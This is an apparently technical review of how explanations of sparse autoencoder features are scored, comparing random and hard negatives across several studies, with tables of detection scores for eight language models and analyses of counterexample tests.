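Decoder similarity can be misleading when a few activation values are enormous. In the middle layers of the models studied in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), such values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. SAEs often reconstruct this direction from many partly aligned features, and two of these features can have high decoder similarity for that reason alone. If each has a squared cosine of 0.2 with the dominant direction, and they point the same way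 along it, the direction adds 0.2 to their cosine similarity, whatever their meanings. Only about 1% of active features were partly aligned in this way, between 38 and 106 per SAE. For those features, though, contexts from some of the nearest neighbours may be no harder as negatives than random text.

A feature's neighbours also depend on the dictionary. Delisle and Tan retrained SAEs with a different random seed, and in the five models where important features were least reproducible, only 47% to 63% of features had a close match in the other SAE. A second training run can therefore give otherwise the same feature different neighbours, and so different negatives. A feature's ten nearest neighbours are also likely to be much closer in an SAE with a million features than in one with 16,000. The test therefore gets harder as the dictionary grows, and two SAEs with equally good explanations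 could get different scores. Random negatives have the opposite bias, in favour of large dictionaries.

The method can only find near-misses that activate some neighbouring feature. If the SAE has no feature for "sold" in the active voice, the test will include such sentences only if they activate a neighbour for another reason. Rare neighbours may never activate in the sample, in which case they provide no contexts. Taking the neighbours' strongest examples, as EleutherAI did, also leaves out the weaker and more ambiguous ones, which may be where the boundary between two features lies.

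### Contexts that share the activating token

The most direct way to test whether the explanation "the word 'sold'" is too broad is to look up sentences that contain "sold". Paulo and colleagues objected that random negatives seldom contain the activating token, and searching for that token fixes this problem. The search needs neither an encoder nor decoder directions. The tester uses the recorded activations to count the tokens on which the feature activates, finds contexts that contain the same tokens while the feature is off, and samples them in the same proportions. If 80% of a feature's activations are on "sold" and 20% are on "auctioned", then 80% of the negatives are chosen for containing "sold" and 20% for containing "auctioned".

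In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) suggest using a feature's frequent tokens to find contexts where one would expect it to activate but it doesn't. They present this as a future improvement, and their own tests use an ordinary buffer of non-activating contexts.

Common words provide many near-miss contexts. With the earlier illustrative figures for "stop", a sample of 312,500 contexts contains about 1,400 in which the word occurs and the feature is off. Such contexts are scarce when a word is rare or the feature activates on most of its occurrences. If a word occurs in 0.01% of contexts and activates the feature nine times out of ten, the same sample contains about three negatives.

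If a feature activates on every "sold", it has no negatives of this kind, and "the word 'sold'" is a correct explanation. EleutherAI devised a quick test for such features in GPT-2. It looked for features with at most twenty different tokens among the top 80% of their activations, placed each of those tokens among 19 randomly chosen ones, and checked whether the feature still activated. In a random sample of 1,000 features, a substantial portion of those in the earlier layers were independent of context by this test. A tester could run it first and use token-matched negatives only for features that depend on context.

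How well matching works depends on how many tokens a feature activates on. Kurochkin and colleagues measure this with token entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the feature's activations that fall on token $i$. A feature that activates only on "sold" has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally often on 200 different tokens has an entropy of about 5.3 (with natural logarithms). Matching is easy in the first case. In the second, fifty negatives can't cover all the tokens, and many of the tokens are probably common words that say little about the feature.

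Kurochkin and colleagues also found that features with low token entropy tend to get better explanation scores. This may partly be due to their negatives. If a feature activates only on "sold", the explanation "the word 'sold'" separates its positives almost perfectly from text without that word, even if the feature also depends on grammar and the explanation omits this. An explanation of a feature that activates on 200 different tokens can't score well by naming just one of them. Their new type of SAE produces features with lower token entropy and higher scores than a standard SAE. The explanations may really be better, but a test without token-matched negatives is least able to show this for low-entropy features.

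This method can't catch an explanation that includes words the feature doesn't respond to. Suppose a feature activates on every "Tuesday" and its explanation is "days of the week". No context contains "Tuesday" with the feature off, so the method finds nothing to test and never retrieves sentences about Wednesday. Embedding retrieval would probably find some of those sentences, and so would a search of contexts where a neighbouring "Wednesday" feature activates. A smaller problem is that the same word can appear as different tokens. "Sold" at the start of a sentence and "sold" in the middle are usually different tokens, so a search for only one misses some occurrences of the word.

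### Activating contexts with the wrong tokens marked

A fuzzing test can reuse positive examples as negatives by marking the wrong tokens, for example "farmhouse" instead of "sold" in "The farmhouse was sold". Because the text is unchanged, the scorer can reject the negative only if the explanation helps it locate the activating token.

In Kurochkin and colleagues' fuzzing test, half of the examples are activating contexts with the correct tokens marked, a quarter are activating contexts with the wrong tokens marked, and a quarter are non-activating contexts with random tokens marked. The test has up to 64 positives and 64 negatives per feature, and the scorer, Qwen3-14B, judges up to eight examples at a time.

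If a scorer applies the two wrong explanations of the "was sold" feature literally to this mixture, only one of them loses points. "News about house sales" doesn't distinguish one token from another, so the scorer accepts every mark in a property article. Recall is 1, but the scorer wrongly accepts all the mismarked positives, which are half of the negatives, and balanced accuracy drops to 0.75. With "the word 'sold'", the scorer accepts "sold" and rejects both "farmhouse" and the random marks in other texts, so balanced accuracy is 1.00. Wrong marks therefore lower the score of an explanation that is vague about the token, but not of one that names the right token and leaves out the necessary context. To catch the missing context, a fuzzing test has to include sentences where "sold" is marked but the feature is off, which combines marking with token matching.

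The test may also be too hard for the scorer. EleutherAI suspected that this was why its scorer missed wrong marks. A low score on such examples may therefore reflect the scorer more than the explanation. Kurochkin and colleagues' fuzzing score combines mismarked positives with randomly marked negatives, so it doesn't show whether a newer model is better at catching wrong marks.

Marks can also give away the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. The negatives are non-activating contexts in which a program has marked tokens. The program marks only the more strongly activating tokens in a positive, but it bases the number of marks in a negative on all the tokens that activate in the positives, including weak ones. As a result, negatives have 3.6 marks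 on average and positives have 1.9. A rule that knows the number used for the negatives and only counts marks reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

A simpler rule that doesn't need the number labels the examples with the most marks in a run as negative. It scored 0.902 on 500 new GPT-2 features, against 0.844 for the language models, though the comparison was inconclusive on a small set of Gemma runs. The current version of Delphi gives negatives away differently, by marking every one at index 24 in its default 32-token windows. Only 4.3% of positives have a mark there, so a rule that labels any example marked at index 24 as negative gets all the negatives and 95.7% of the positives right, for a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

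The language models don't seem to exploit this. Neither of the two scorers Chen tested followed the number of marks, and when he removed the cues for one of them, a Llama model, its score stayed about the same. So the cues probably haven't inflated the published scores. Still, a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for an explanation when counting marks gets 0.97.

Chen gives an exact limit on what any rule can achieve from the marks alone:

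$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big).$$

$P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of marks in positives and negatives. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If negatives have the same number of marks as positives, in the same positions and equally often, no such rule can score above 0.50.

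A tester could try to create wrongly marked examples by copying the marks from one positive onto another. But 91.3% of the activating examples on Neuronpedia have their strongest activation on the middle token, so the copied marks would usually land on the correct token again. Chen recommends cutting the windows at random offsets, which solves this problem. The same precaution makes sense for token-matched negatives in detection. If "sold" is always in the middle of the positives but can be anywhere in the negatives, a scorer can use its position to tell them apart, even without marks.

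Applied to the "was sold" feature, the four methods compare as follows:

| Method | What stays the same | Example of a negative | Wrong explanation it exposes best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding retrieval | Topic and general meaning | "The farmhouse has been on the market since May." | "News about house sales" | The same word or construction in texts on other topics |
| Neighbouring features | Activation of a feature with a similar decoder direction | "The captain sold his teammates short", if a neighbour activates on it | "The word 'sold'" | Near-misses that activate no neighbour; without filtering, it also counts some positives as negatives |
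| Shared token | The activating word | "A young couple sold the farmhouse in May." | "The word 'sold'" | Explanations that extend to other words, such as "days of the week" for "Tuesday" |
| Wrong tokens marked | The entire passage | "The farmhouse was sold", with "farmhouse" marked | "News about house sales" | Explanations that name the right word but leave out the context it needs |

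## Scores for the same explanation under random and hard negatives

The simplest way to see what hard negatives do is to score an explanation against random negatives, then score the same explanation again against near-misses. Recall depends only on the positives, so any change in balanced accuracy has to come from the false-positive rate. For two explanations A and B of the same feature, with recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$,

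$$\text{BA}_A - \text{BA}_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(R_A - R_B) - (F_A - F_B)\big].$$

If near-misses raise $F$ by 0.3 for both explanations, both scores fall by 0.15 and A's lead over B stays the same. The order changes only if near-misses hurt one explanation more than the other. Suppose A is broad, with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 on random text and 0.60 on near-misses. B is narrower, with a recall of 0.80 and false-positive rates of 0.01 and 0.20. A wins on random negatives, 0.95 to 0.895, and loses on hard ones, 0.675 to 0.80. (These numbers are invented.)

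If hard negatives lower all scores without changing their order, published scores are too high, but the choice of explanation, explainer or SAE stays the same. A change in order would affect that choice, but it is harder to establish because competing scores are often only a few hundredths apart.

### Eight models, tested with neighbours' contexts

Delisle and Tan compared scores under random and hard negatives on SAEs for eight language models. For each SAE, they took the 100 features with the highest ablation damage, meaning those whose removal from the SAE's reconstruction most increases the model's prediction error, and 100 random active features as controls. An explainer wrote one sentence about each feature after seeing up to 30 positives, some very strong and some from each quarter of the activation range. The test used different Wikipedia articles, with up to 50 positives per feature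 and either 50 random negatives or up to 50 hard ones. The hard negatives were contexts where the feature was inactive but a feature with a similar decoder direction was active.

Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each wrote explanations and scored the other's. The scorer's confidence was its log odds of "Yes" over "No", and the score was AUROC. Unlike a count of yes answers, AUROC doesn't change if the scorer becomes equally more inclined to say yes to every example. It falls only if the hard negatives rank higher relative to the positives than the random negatives did.

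These are the mean scores for ordinary SAEs, with random negatives before the arrow and hard negatives after it:

| Model | Controls, Qwen explains | Controls, Mistral explains | High-damage, Qwen explains | High-damage, Mistral explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 → 0.677 | 0.714 → 0.672 | 0.470 → 0.411 | 0.665 → 0.629 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 → 0.641 | 0.704 → 0.638 | 0.566 → 0.539 | 0.626 → 0.589 |
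| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 → 0.668 | 0.734 → 0.665 | 0.551 → 0.475 | 0.669 → 0.554 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 → 0.700 | 0.791 → 0.713 | 0.568 → 0.527 | 0.645 → 0.594 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 → 0.670 | 0.764 → 0.673 | 0.521 → 0.509 | 0.586 → 0.625 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 → 0.675 | 0.783 → 0.691 | 0.835 → 0.780 | 0.831 → 0.779 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 → 0.708 | 0.786 → 0.705 | 0.800 → 0.679 | 0.789 → 0.684 |
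| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 → 0.675 | 0.777 → 0.675 | 0.761 → 0.620 | 0.728 → 0.626 |
| Mean drop | 0.115 | 0.078 | 0.067 | 0.057 |

Scores fell in 31 of these 32 comparisons. Hard negatives lowered the control scores for Pythia-160M by 0.07 to 0.08. When van der Ben and colleagues scored features of a Pythia-160M SAE on four corpora, from Wikipedia to GitHub code, the mean detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688. The drop from hard negatives is about twice that range, though the comparison is rough because the SAEs and scorers differ.

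In the harder test, where all the negatives are near-misses, the control explanations lost 30% to 39% of their margin over chance. The explanation "the word 'stop'" would lose all of it and drop to 0.50. An average loss of 39% could mean that every explanation is somewhat too broad, or that two in five are as bad as "stop" and the rest are fine.

Scores in EleutherAI's neighbour test fell to near chance, but some of its negatives were mislabelled. Delisle and Tan kept only contexts where the feature was inactive, and their control features still scored about 0.68. This is consistent with the suspicion that mislabelling caused much of the drop in EleutherAI's test. But Delisle and Tan's SAEs are small, with 3,072 to 16,384 features, so a feature's nearest neighbours are probably less similar to it than they would be in a large SAE.

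The size of the drop supports this. In the two smallest SAEs, for GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, control scores fell by an average of 0.079 when Qwen wrote the explanations and 0.054 when Mistral did. In the four largest, which have more than 14,000 features each, they fell by 0.133 and 0.091. The four largest SAEs scored higher than the two smallest by 0.07 or slightly more with random negatives, but by only 0.02 to 0.03 with hard negatives, so most of their apparent advantage depended on the choice of negatives. The larger SAEs also belong to larger models, so dictionary size may not be the cause of these differences.

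These results don't establish that the explanations caused the drop, because the scorer's task changes with the negatives while the explanation stays fixed. A scorer that confuses similar passages would lose points on near-misses even with a perfect explanation. Delisle and Tan always swapped the explainer and scorer together, so the larger drop when Qwen explained could come from Qwen's explanations or from Mistral's scoring. Having both models score both sets of explanations would separate these two possible causes. Testing a few features whose rules are known exactly would show how much the score of a correct explanation drops.

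### Which rankings change

With Qwen explaining and Mistral scoring, the control features of all eight models got higher scores against random negatives than with the roles reversed. The average lead was 0.035. Against hard negatives it was gone. Four models were slightly ahead, three were slightly behind, one was tied, and the average difference was −0.002. Someone choosing between the two pairings on random negatives would pick Qwen as the explainer every time, and would have no reason to on hard ones. (For the high-damage features, the pairing with Mistral as explainer has the higher average with either kind of negative.)

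The gap between control and high-damage features holds up better under hard negatives. It is widest in GPT-2, the three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, where many high-damage features mostly rebuild the dominant direction that enormous activation values create. With random negatives, the controls in these five models scored higher by an average of 0.23 when Qwen wrote the explanations and 0.10 when Mistral did. Hard negatives narrowed the gaps to 0.18 and 0.07, but the controls still scored higher in every case. Some narrowing was inevitable, since scores already near 0.5 can't fall much further.

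In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the high-damage features outscored the controls by more on hard negatives (0.11 and 0.09) than on random ones (0.02 and 0.05). Many of the features that rebuild Llama's dominant direction activate almost exclusively on the special token at the start of a text. An explanation that mentions the start of the text would be easy to apply with either kind of negative, which may be why the high-damage features' scores hardly fell.

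The comparison that matters most to Delisle and Tan is between two kinds of SAE. Their proposed fix, called bypass, removes the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE and adds it back to the output afterwards. They report that in the five affected models this raises the scores of high-damage features, with either explainer. That statement concerns random negatives. The next table gives the bypass scores for both kinds of negative, together with the difference from the ordinary SAE:

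| Model | Bypass, Qwen explains | Difference | Bypass, Mistral explains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.727 → 0.633 | +0.257 → +0.222 | 0.715 → 0.619 | +0.050 → −0.010 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.737 → 0.618 | +0.171 → +0.079 | 0.708 → 0.615 | +0.082 → +0.026 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.732 → 0.621 | +0.181 → +0.146 | 0.743 → 0.631 | +0.074 → +0.077 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.757 → 0.636 | +0.189 → +0.109 | 0.737 → 0.608 | +0.092 → +0.014 |
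| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.722 → 0.629 | +0.201 → +0.120 | 0.699 → 0.621 | +0.113 → −0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.742 → 0.599 | −0.093 → −0.181 | 0.733 → 0.581 | −0.098 → −0.198 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.760 → 0.623 | −0.040 → −0.056 | 0.751 → 0.629 | −0.038 → −0.055 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.768 → 0.602 | +0.007 → −0.018 | 0.757 → 0.629 | +0.029 → +0.003 |

With Qwen as the explainer, bypass keeps a clear lead in all five affected models, although its average lead falls from 0.20 to 0.14. With Mistral, the average lead falls from 0.08 to 0.02, and bypass ends up level or slightly behind in GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan give 95% intervals only for random negatives, where the leads with Mistral are uncertain by ±0.04 to 0.05. If the hard-negative figures are about as uncertain, then of the five models, only Pythia-1.4B has a lead distinguishable from zero. In Llama, where bypass was already behind, its deficit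 doubles.

The ordinary SAE and the bypass SAE were scored against different hard negatives, so the ranking that hard negatives appear to partly overturn does not come from a single shared test. Each SAE's hard negatives come from the neighbours of its own features, and the two SAEs have different features. In the ordinary SAE, the dominant direction makes many high-damage features look related when they are not, so their neighbours' contexts may be too easy to serve as hard negatives.

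The drops fit this reading. Scores for control features fell by about the same amount under both kinds of SAE, 0.115 and 0.107 with Qwen explaining and 0.078 and 0.073 with Mistral explaining. Scores for high-damage features fell about twice as much under bypass, 0.123 against 0.067 with Qwen and 0.114 against 0.057 with Mistral. Only one score rose, from 0.586 to 0.625, for the high-damage features of the ordinary Qwen-2.5-7B SAE, where the dominant direction holds 99.9% of the variance. A rise of that size could come from noise or easier negatives, but not from a floor at 0.5. So the hard-negative figures probably understate the advantage of bypass. Near-misses chosen by shared token or by embedding would make a fairer comparison, because they don't depend on either SAE's decoder.

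Within the bypass SAEs, the gap between the controls and the high-damage features was also larger on hard negatives than on random ones. With Mistral as the explainer, the controls scored an average of 0.02 higher than the high-damage features on random negatives, but scored lower in two of the eight models. On hard negatives they scored higher in all eight, by an average of 0.06. The features that matter most to the model's predictions therefore seem to have less precise explanations, unless the larger gap arises because their neighbours are closer to them.

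### Rankings of single features

Averages over 100 features are fairly stable. Scores of single features are not, and anyone who wants to show that hard negatives reorder them has to deal with this first. Van der Ben and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

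When only the random draw of activating examples changed, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for detection was 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B. Mean scores hardly changed, but the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

So two runs of the same test, both with random negatives, would rank features almost independently. A correlation of 0.2 between random-negative and hard-negative scores in such a setup would not show that the two tests measure different things, because two runs of the random-negative test correlate no better. The noise should be smaller with 50 positives and 50 negatives per feature instead of ten of each, as in Delisle and Tan's test, but a study of rankings would still need to report how well repeated runs of each test agree.

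Chen made a comparison of this kind, but it changed the contexts in other ways. He had Jev, a commercial model that chooses among declared answers instead of generating text, simulate the activations of 49 GPT-2 features, first on Neuronpedia's stored snippets and then on longer windows that he cut himself. The mean correlation with the true activations fell from 0.478 to 0.331, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, against ceilings of 0.93 and 0.89 estimated by splitting each set in half. A further experiment indicated that window length caused the fall, so this isn't evidence about near-misses, but it does show that the mean score can drop by almost a third while the features stay in largely the same order.

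### Changing only the marks

Replacing the negatives does not always lower scores. When Chen removed the giveaway marks from Neuronpedia's fuzzing negatives, the score from Llama 3.1 70B changed by −0.001, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.003. The score from Gemma 3 27B, which replaced a retired Gemini scorer, rose by 0.028.

He then checked a published ranking. Paulo and colleagues had found that the 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B scores 0.03 higher on fuzzing than the 16,000-feature one. With matched marks and Llama as the scorer, the gap changed by 0.004, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.015, so the larger SAE still scored higher. This removes one possible objection to the ranking. The objection that random negatives favour large dictionaries remains, because the negative texts were no closer to the positives than before.

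### Close negative sentences

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use similarity to find what they call close negative sentences. They report that these sentences falsify explanations more effectively and that evaluating with them exposes biases in existing interpretability methods. They fault machine-written explanations for being too broad and for ignoring polysemanticity, where one feature activates on several unrelated things.

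A broad explanation, such as "stop", loses points when close negatives replace random ones, but an explanation that ignores polysemanticity may be too narrow to lose any. For the feature that activates on both "buffer" and "Buffy", the explanation "chemical buffers" misses every positive about the television character. If it covers half the positives and no negatives, it scores 0.75 on either test. An explanation vague enough to cover both meanings might score 0.90 on random negatives and 0.60 on close ones. The narrow explanation would then rank first on close negatives, despite missing half the positives. Anyone using close negatives to compare explainers should therefore report recall separately.

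### Trained SAEs and partly random ones

The most important comparison is between trained SAEs and SAEs that ought to be worse. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding some of each SAE's parts at or near random values. If explanation scores reflect what an SAE has learned, these SAEs should score much lower than ordinary ones.

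In one version of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), called Soft-Frozen, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Its features got a mean explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. In another version, the encoder stayed random, which largely fixes in advance what each feature responds to. About 30% of its features still scored above 0.7.

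The Soft-Frozen SAE is less random than it sounds, because training can still change it a lot. Its encoder is trained freely, and a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction that training favours. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

Korznikov and colleagues also computed their scores with random negatives. They tested 200 features per SAE, each on 50 activating and 50 non-activating sequences, and used GPT-4o-mini to both write and score the explanations. The score was accuracy, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.90 is two sequences in a hundred. One explanation they quote is "terms related to measurements and quantities", a broad category that random text can hardly test.

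Near-misses could therefore distinguish the two kinds of SAE. If the partly random features activate on a haphazard selection of measurement terms, while the trained features follow a definite rule that their explanations capture, only the trained features would keep their scores. If both sets of scores fell equally, the challenge to explanation scores would be much stronger, because it would no longer depend on easy negatives.

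Neighbouring features would be a poor source of near-misses for this comparison. Korznikov and colleagues also trained an SAE whose decoder directions stay completely random. If those 73,728 directions are spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions, the nearest neighbour of a typical feature has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. The neighbour's contexts would be little harder than random text, while the trained SAE would be tested on contexts from features that really are related. The random SAE could score higher just because its test was easier. Sentences that share the activating token would avoid this problem, since the tester can find them without using the decoder.

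## Counterexamples written to break an explanation

A tester can also have a language model write test sentences from the explanation. If the explanation is that a feature activates on the word "stop", the feature should activate on any new sentence that contains "stop". The tester runs a few such sentences through the model that contains the feature, and each one that leaves the feature inactive is a counterexample. No scorer has to classify anything, so a weak scorer can't lower the result, as it could in Delisle and Tan's comparison.

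This test needs very few sentences. In the running example, only a tenth of the contexts with "stop" activate the feature. If the written sentences had the same proportions, the chance that all five activate it would be 1 in 100,000, whereas the broad explanation passes a test with 100 random negatives 64% of the time. But the sentences a language model writes may not have those proportions. EleutherAI tried a version of this test in 2024, with ten sentences per explanation, and pointed out that a model given the explanation "stop" might write only sentences with "don't". If nine in ten of its sentences had "don't", all five would activate the feature 59% of the time.

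*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) describes a real feature of the "stop" type. It activates on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". One of the paper's scores, Clarity, measures how well the feature's activation distinguishes texts written to fit the description from random corpus texts. For two other scores, a language model rates how strongly corpus texts express the description. "Belt" does well on those two, probably because other kinds of belt are rare in the sample. It does badly on Clarity because new sentences about belts don't activate the feature.

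### Neurons with high scores

An early audit along these lines took explanations that had already passed a test with random text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, sampled 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in Bills and colleagues' simulation test. By their count there were about 1,700 of these, or the top 0.6%. They treated each explanation $E$ as a set of strings $S(E)$ and tested the claim that the neuron activates on all of them and on nothing else:

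$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in S(E),$$

where $a(q)$ is the neuron's activation on the string $q$.

For the first half of the claim, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or short phrases that fit the explanation and then wrote a sentence around each. For "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", the list includes "grateful" and "forgive". A listed word that leaves the neuron inactive lowers the explanation's precision.

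For the second half, the researchers searched a corpus for strings on which the neuron does activate and used GPT-3.5 to identify which of them fit the explanation. Given 20 strings and the explanation "color-related words", it picked out "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue". The explanation doesn't cover the other 15, including "phoenix", "hawaii" and "grandchildren", so they lower its recall. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid and removed the rest, along with the ambiguous ones. For explanations about spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly, they used a short program instead.

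Mean precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. So even for these top-scoring explanations, more than a third of the written examples failed to activate the neuron. Within the sample, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, though a strong correlation would be hard to see because the original scores all lie between 0.8 and 1.

These figures show that an explanation can have a high simulation score and still have a high error rate. They aren't estimates for ordinary text, because each word on GPT-3.5's list counts once, however rare it is, and recall depends on which activating strings the search collected.

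Huang and colleagues also asked whether several neurons together match an explanation better than one. For each explanation, they took either random neurons or those with the most similar explanations, and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from the activations whether a text fits. These are the F1 scores:

| Neurons given to the probe | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
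| Random | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| With similar explanations | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Without a probe, a random neuron scores 0.00, so the 0.29 in the first column comes from training the probe. The lead of the neurons with similar explanations shrinks from 0.31 to 0.04. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the first few neurons already include most of the relevant ones. However, 16 random neurons with a trained probe also do better than the one neuron the explanation is supposed to describe. A good score for a group of neurons is therefore weak evidence for their explanations.

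The individual errors are more informative than the averages. One neuron has the explanation "days of the week", but the days that fail to activate it are ones without "on" before them. It also activates consistently on names like "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow "on". Because the explanation leaves out the preposition, it is too broad, as the written sentences showed, and also too narrow, as the corpus strings showed.

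Some failures come from the wording of the explanation. Over 30% of Bills and colleagues' explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear what "pizza and related food items" excludes. Another explanation reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. Whoever writes the test has to decide what such explanations cover. Explanations about the form of words leave less to decide, and they had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the others.

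Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect how the model uses the concept. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The capital of Canada is", replaced the values of a group of neurons with their values from a prompt about a different country, and checked whether the answer changed to match that country. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random.

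### Changing one word

Sentences written for the test allow a more exact comparison because they can differ only in the property being tested. Huang and colleagues examined another neuron with the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They wrote sentences that fit the explanation, such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy", and then replaced each adjective with its opposite, in this case "drastic". The neuron activated about as strongly on the altered sentences. It seems to respond to the size of a change, whether large or small, but the explanation covers only small changes.

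They print 18 of these pairs, and four differ in more than the adjective and its article. In three of the four, the other changes come after the adjective. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so these changes can't affect the activation on the adjective, and only the remaining pair is a flawed comparison.

Antonyms explain only some of the errors. Among 100 explanations that missed activating strings, Huang and colleagues found at least six where the missed strings meant the opposite of the explanation, such as "above" for a neuron explained as "below". In most of the others, the neuron also activated on a coherent but unrelated concept, which changing one word in a sentence about the known concept would never produce.

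EleutherAI suggested two edits that could be automated. One replaces the activating token with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature, to check whether an explanation that names a group of words is precise enough. The other uses a masked language model, which fills in blanks, to rewrite the surrounding context. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a model a feature's description and has it edit the feature out of a document. This step could also test the description, because if the description names the wrong property, the edited document should still activate the feature.

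*PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model's activations, builds many of its negatives by such rewriting. For the concept of contrast, it replaces connectives like "however" in a passage with neutral or additive ones. The two versions share a topic but still differ in the replaced words, so a detector of the word "however" would pass as a detector of contrast. The claim in its documentation that using the same passage eliminates all differences in vocabulary and topic is therefore wrong about vocabulary.

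Even a small edit changes several things at once. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) compared edits that change a text's meaning with rewrites that preserve it. The rewrites also shifted the model's internal representations strongly, sometimes more than the changes of meaning did. A drop in activation after an edit therefore does not by itself show that the edited property caused it. The tester also needs a second edit of similar size that keeps the property. For the "stop" feature, the first edit could change "Don't stop here" to "Please stop here", and the second could change it to "Don't stop there". If activation falls from 8 to 0 after the first edit and from 8 to 7 after the second, removing "don't" probably caused most of the first drop.

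### Features that seem to detect reasoning

Written counterexamples matter more when the explanation names something abstract, because no list of words defines it. Several research groups have looked for features that represent reasoning by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text and picking the features with the largest difference. The comparison text works like a set of random negatives. Solutions differ from web pages in style and vocabulary as well as in reasoning, so this method can pick a feature that activates on the word "wait".

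Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested such features in two ways. Their main experiments cover seven layers, three in each of two Gemma 3 models and one in a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. For each layer, they compared feature activations on the Pile, a collection of general text, with activations on each of two sets of reasoning texts, one of hard mathematics problems and one of questions on many subjects. Each of the 14 comparisons gave a list of 100 features ranked by Cohen's $d$, the difference between a feature's mean activations on the two collections divided by their pooled standard deviation.

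First they inserted a few of a feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text, typically three tokens in a passage of 64. They tried eight ways of doing this and kept the strongest effect. Of the 1,400 entries on the lists, 44% showed a large increase in activation ($d$ of at least 0.8), 12% a medium one, 18% a small one and 26% a negligible one. The abstract says that 45% to 90% of features activate after the insertion, but this range includes small effects. The share with large effects is 23% to 66%, depending on the list, and never exceeds 8% in additional runs on two older Gemma 2 models.

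A large $d$ doesn't mean that inserting three tokens raises activation as much as real reasoning text does. For one Gemma layer, Ma and colleagues report a mean activation of 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning text, and they conclude that the inserted tokens match reasoning text. But the medians are 26, 69 and 144, so the insertion raised the median by only about a third of the difference between ordinary and reasoning text.

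The second test was for features on which the tokens had a negligible effect. Gemini 3 Pro received each feature's top tokens and some activating texts, and proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample, five of each per round:

- A false positive is a text without reasoning that contains the pattern. It counts if the feature's activation exceeds half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
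- A false negative is a paraphrase of a reasoning text that keeps the reasoning but avoids the pattern. It counts if activation stays below 5% of that maximum.

The search stopped after three valid counterexamples of each kind or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified the feature from all the evidence. It classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, and 236 as confounds with high confidence. The same procedure also found no genuine reasoning features among 117 features from three other models.

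For example, the texts that most strongly activate feature 14872 in Gemma 3 4B include one about sharing four bananas between two friends, in which the narrator recognizes a division problem and concludes "I should divide" one number by the other. Gemini proposed that the feature detects a first-person style of planning, with phrases like "I need to" and "I should", though "reasoning about division" would also be a natural label. It wrote a text about assembling a bookshelf, in which the narrator needs to determine which board goes at the bottom and should look for the pre-drilled holes. The feature activated strongly. Gemini then rewrote the banana problem without the first person, saying that with four bananas and two buddies, "division is the necessary operation". The feature stayed almost completely off, even though the arithmetic was the same.

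The banana paraphrase is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how broadly one defines reasoning. It still contains the calculation, but the feature no longer activates on it. Working out which board is the bottom one is arguably reasoning too, and so is checking whether a car's tyres need air, as the narrator does in another of Gemini's examples for this feature. If these texts count as reasoning, they aren't false positives.

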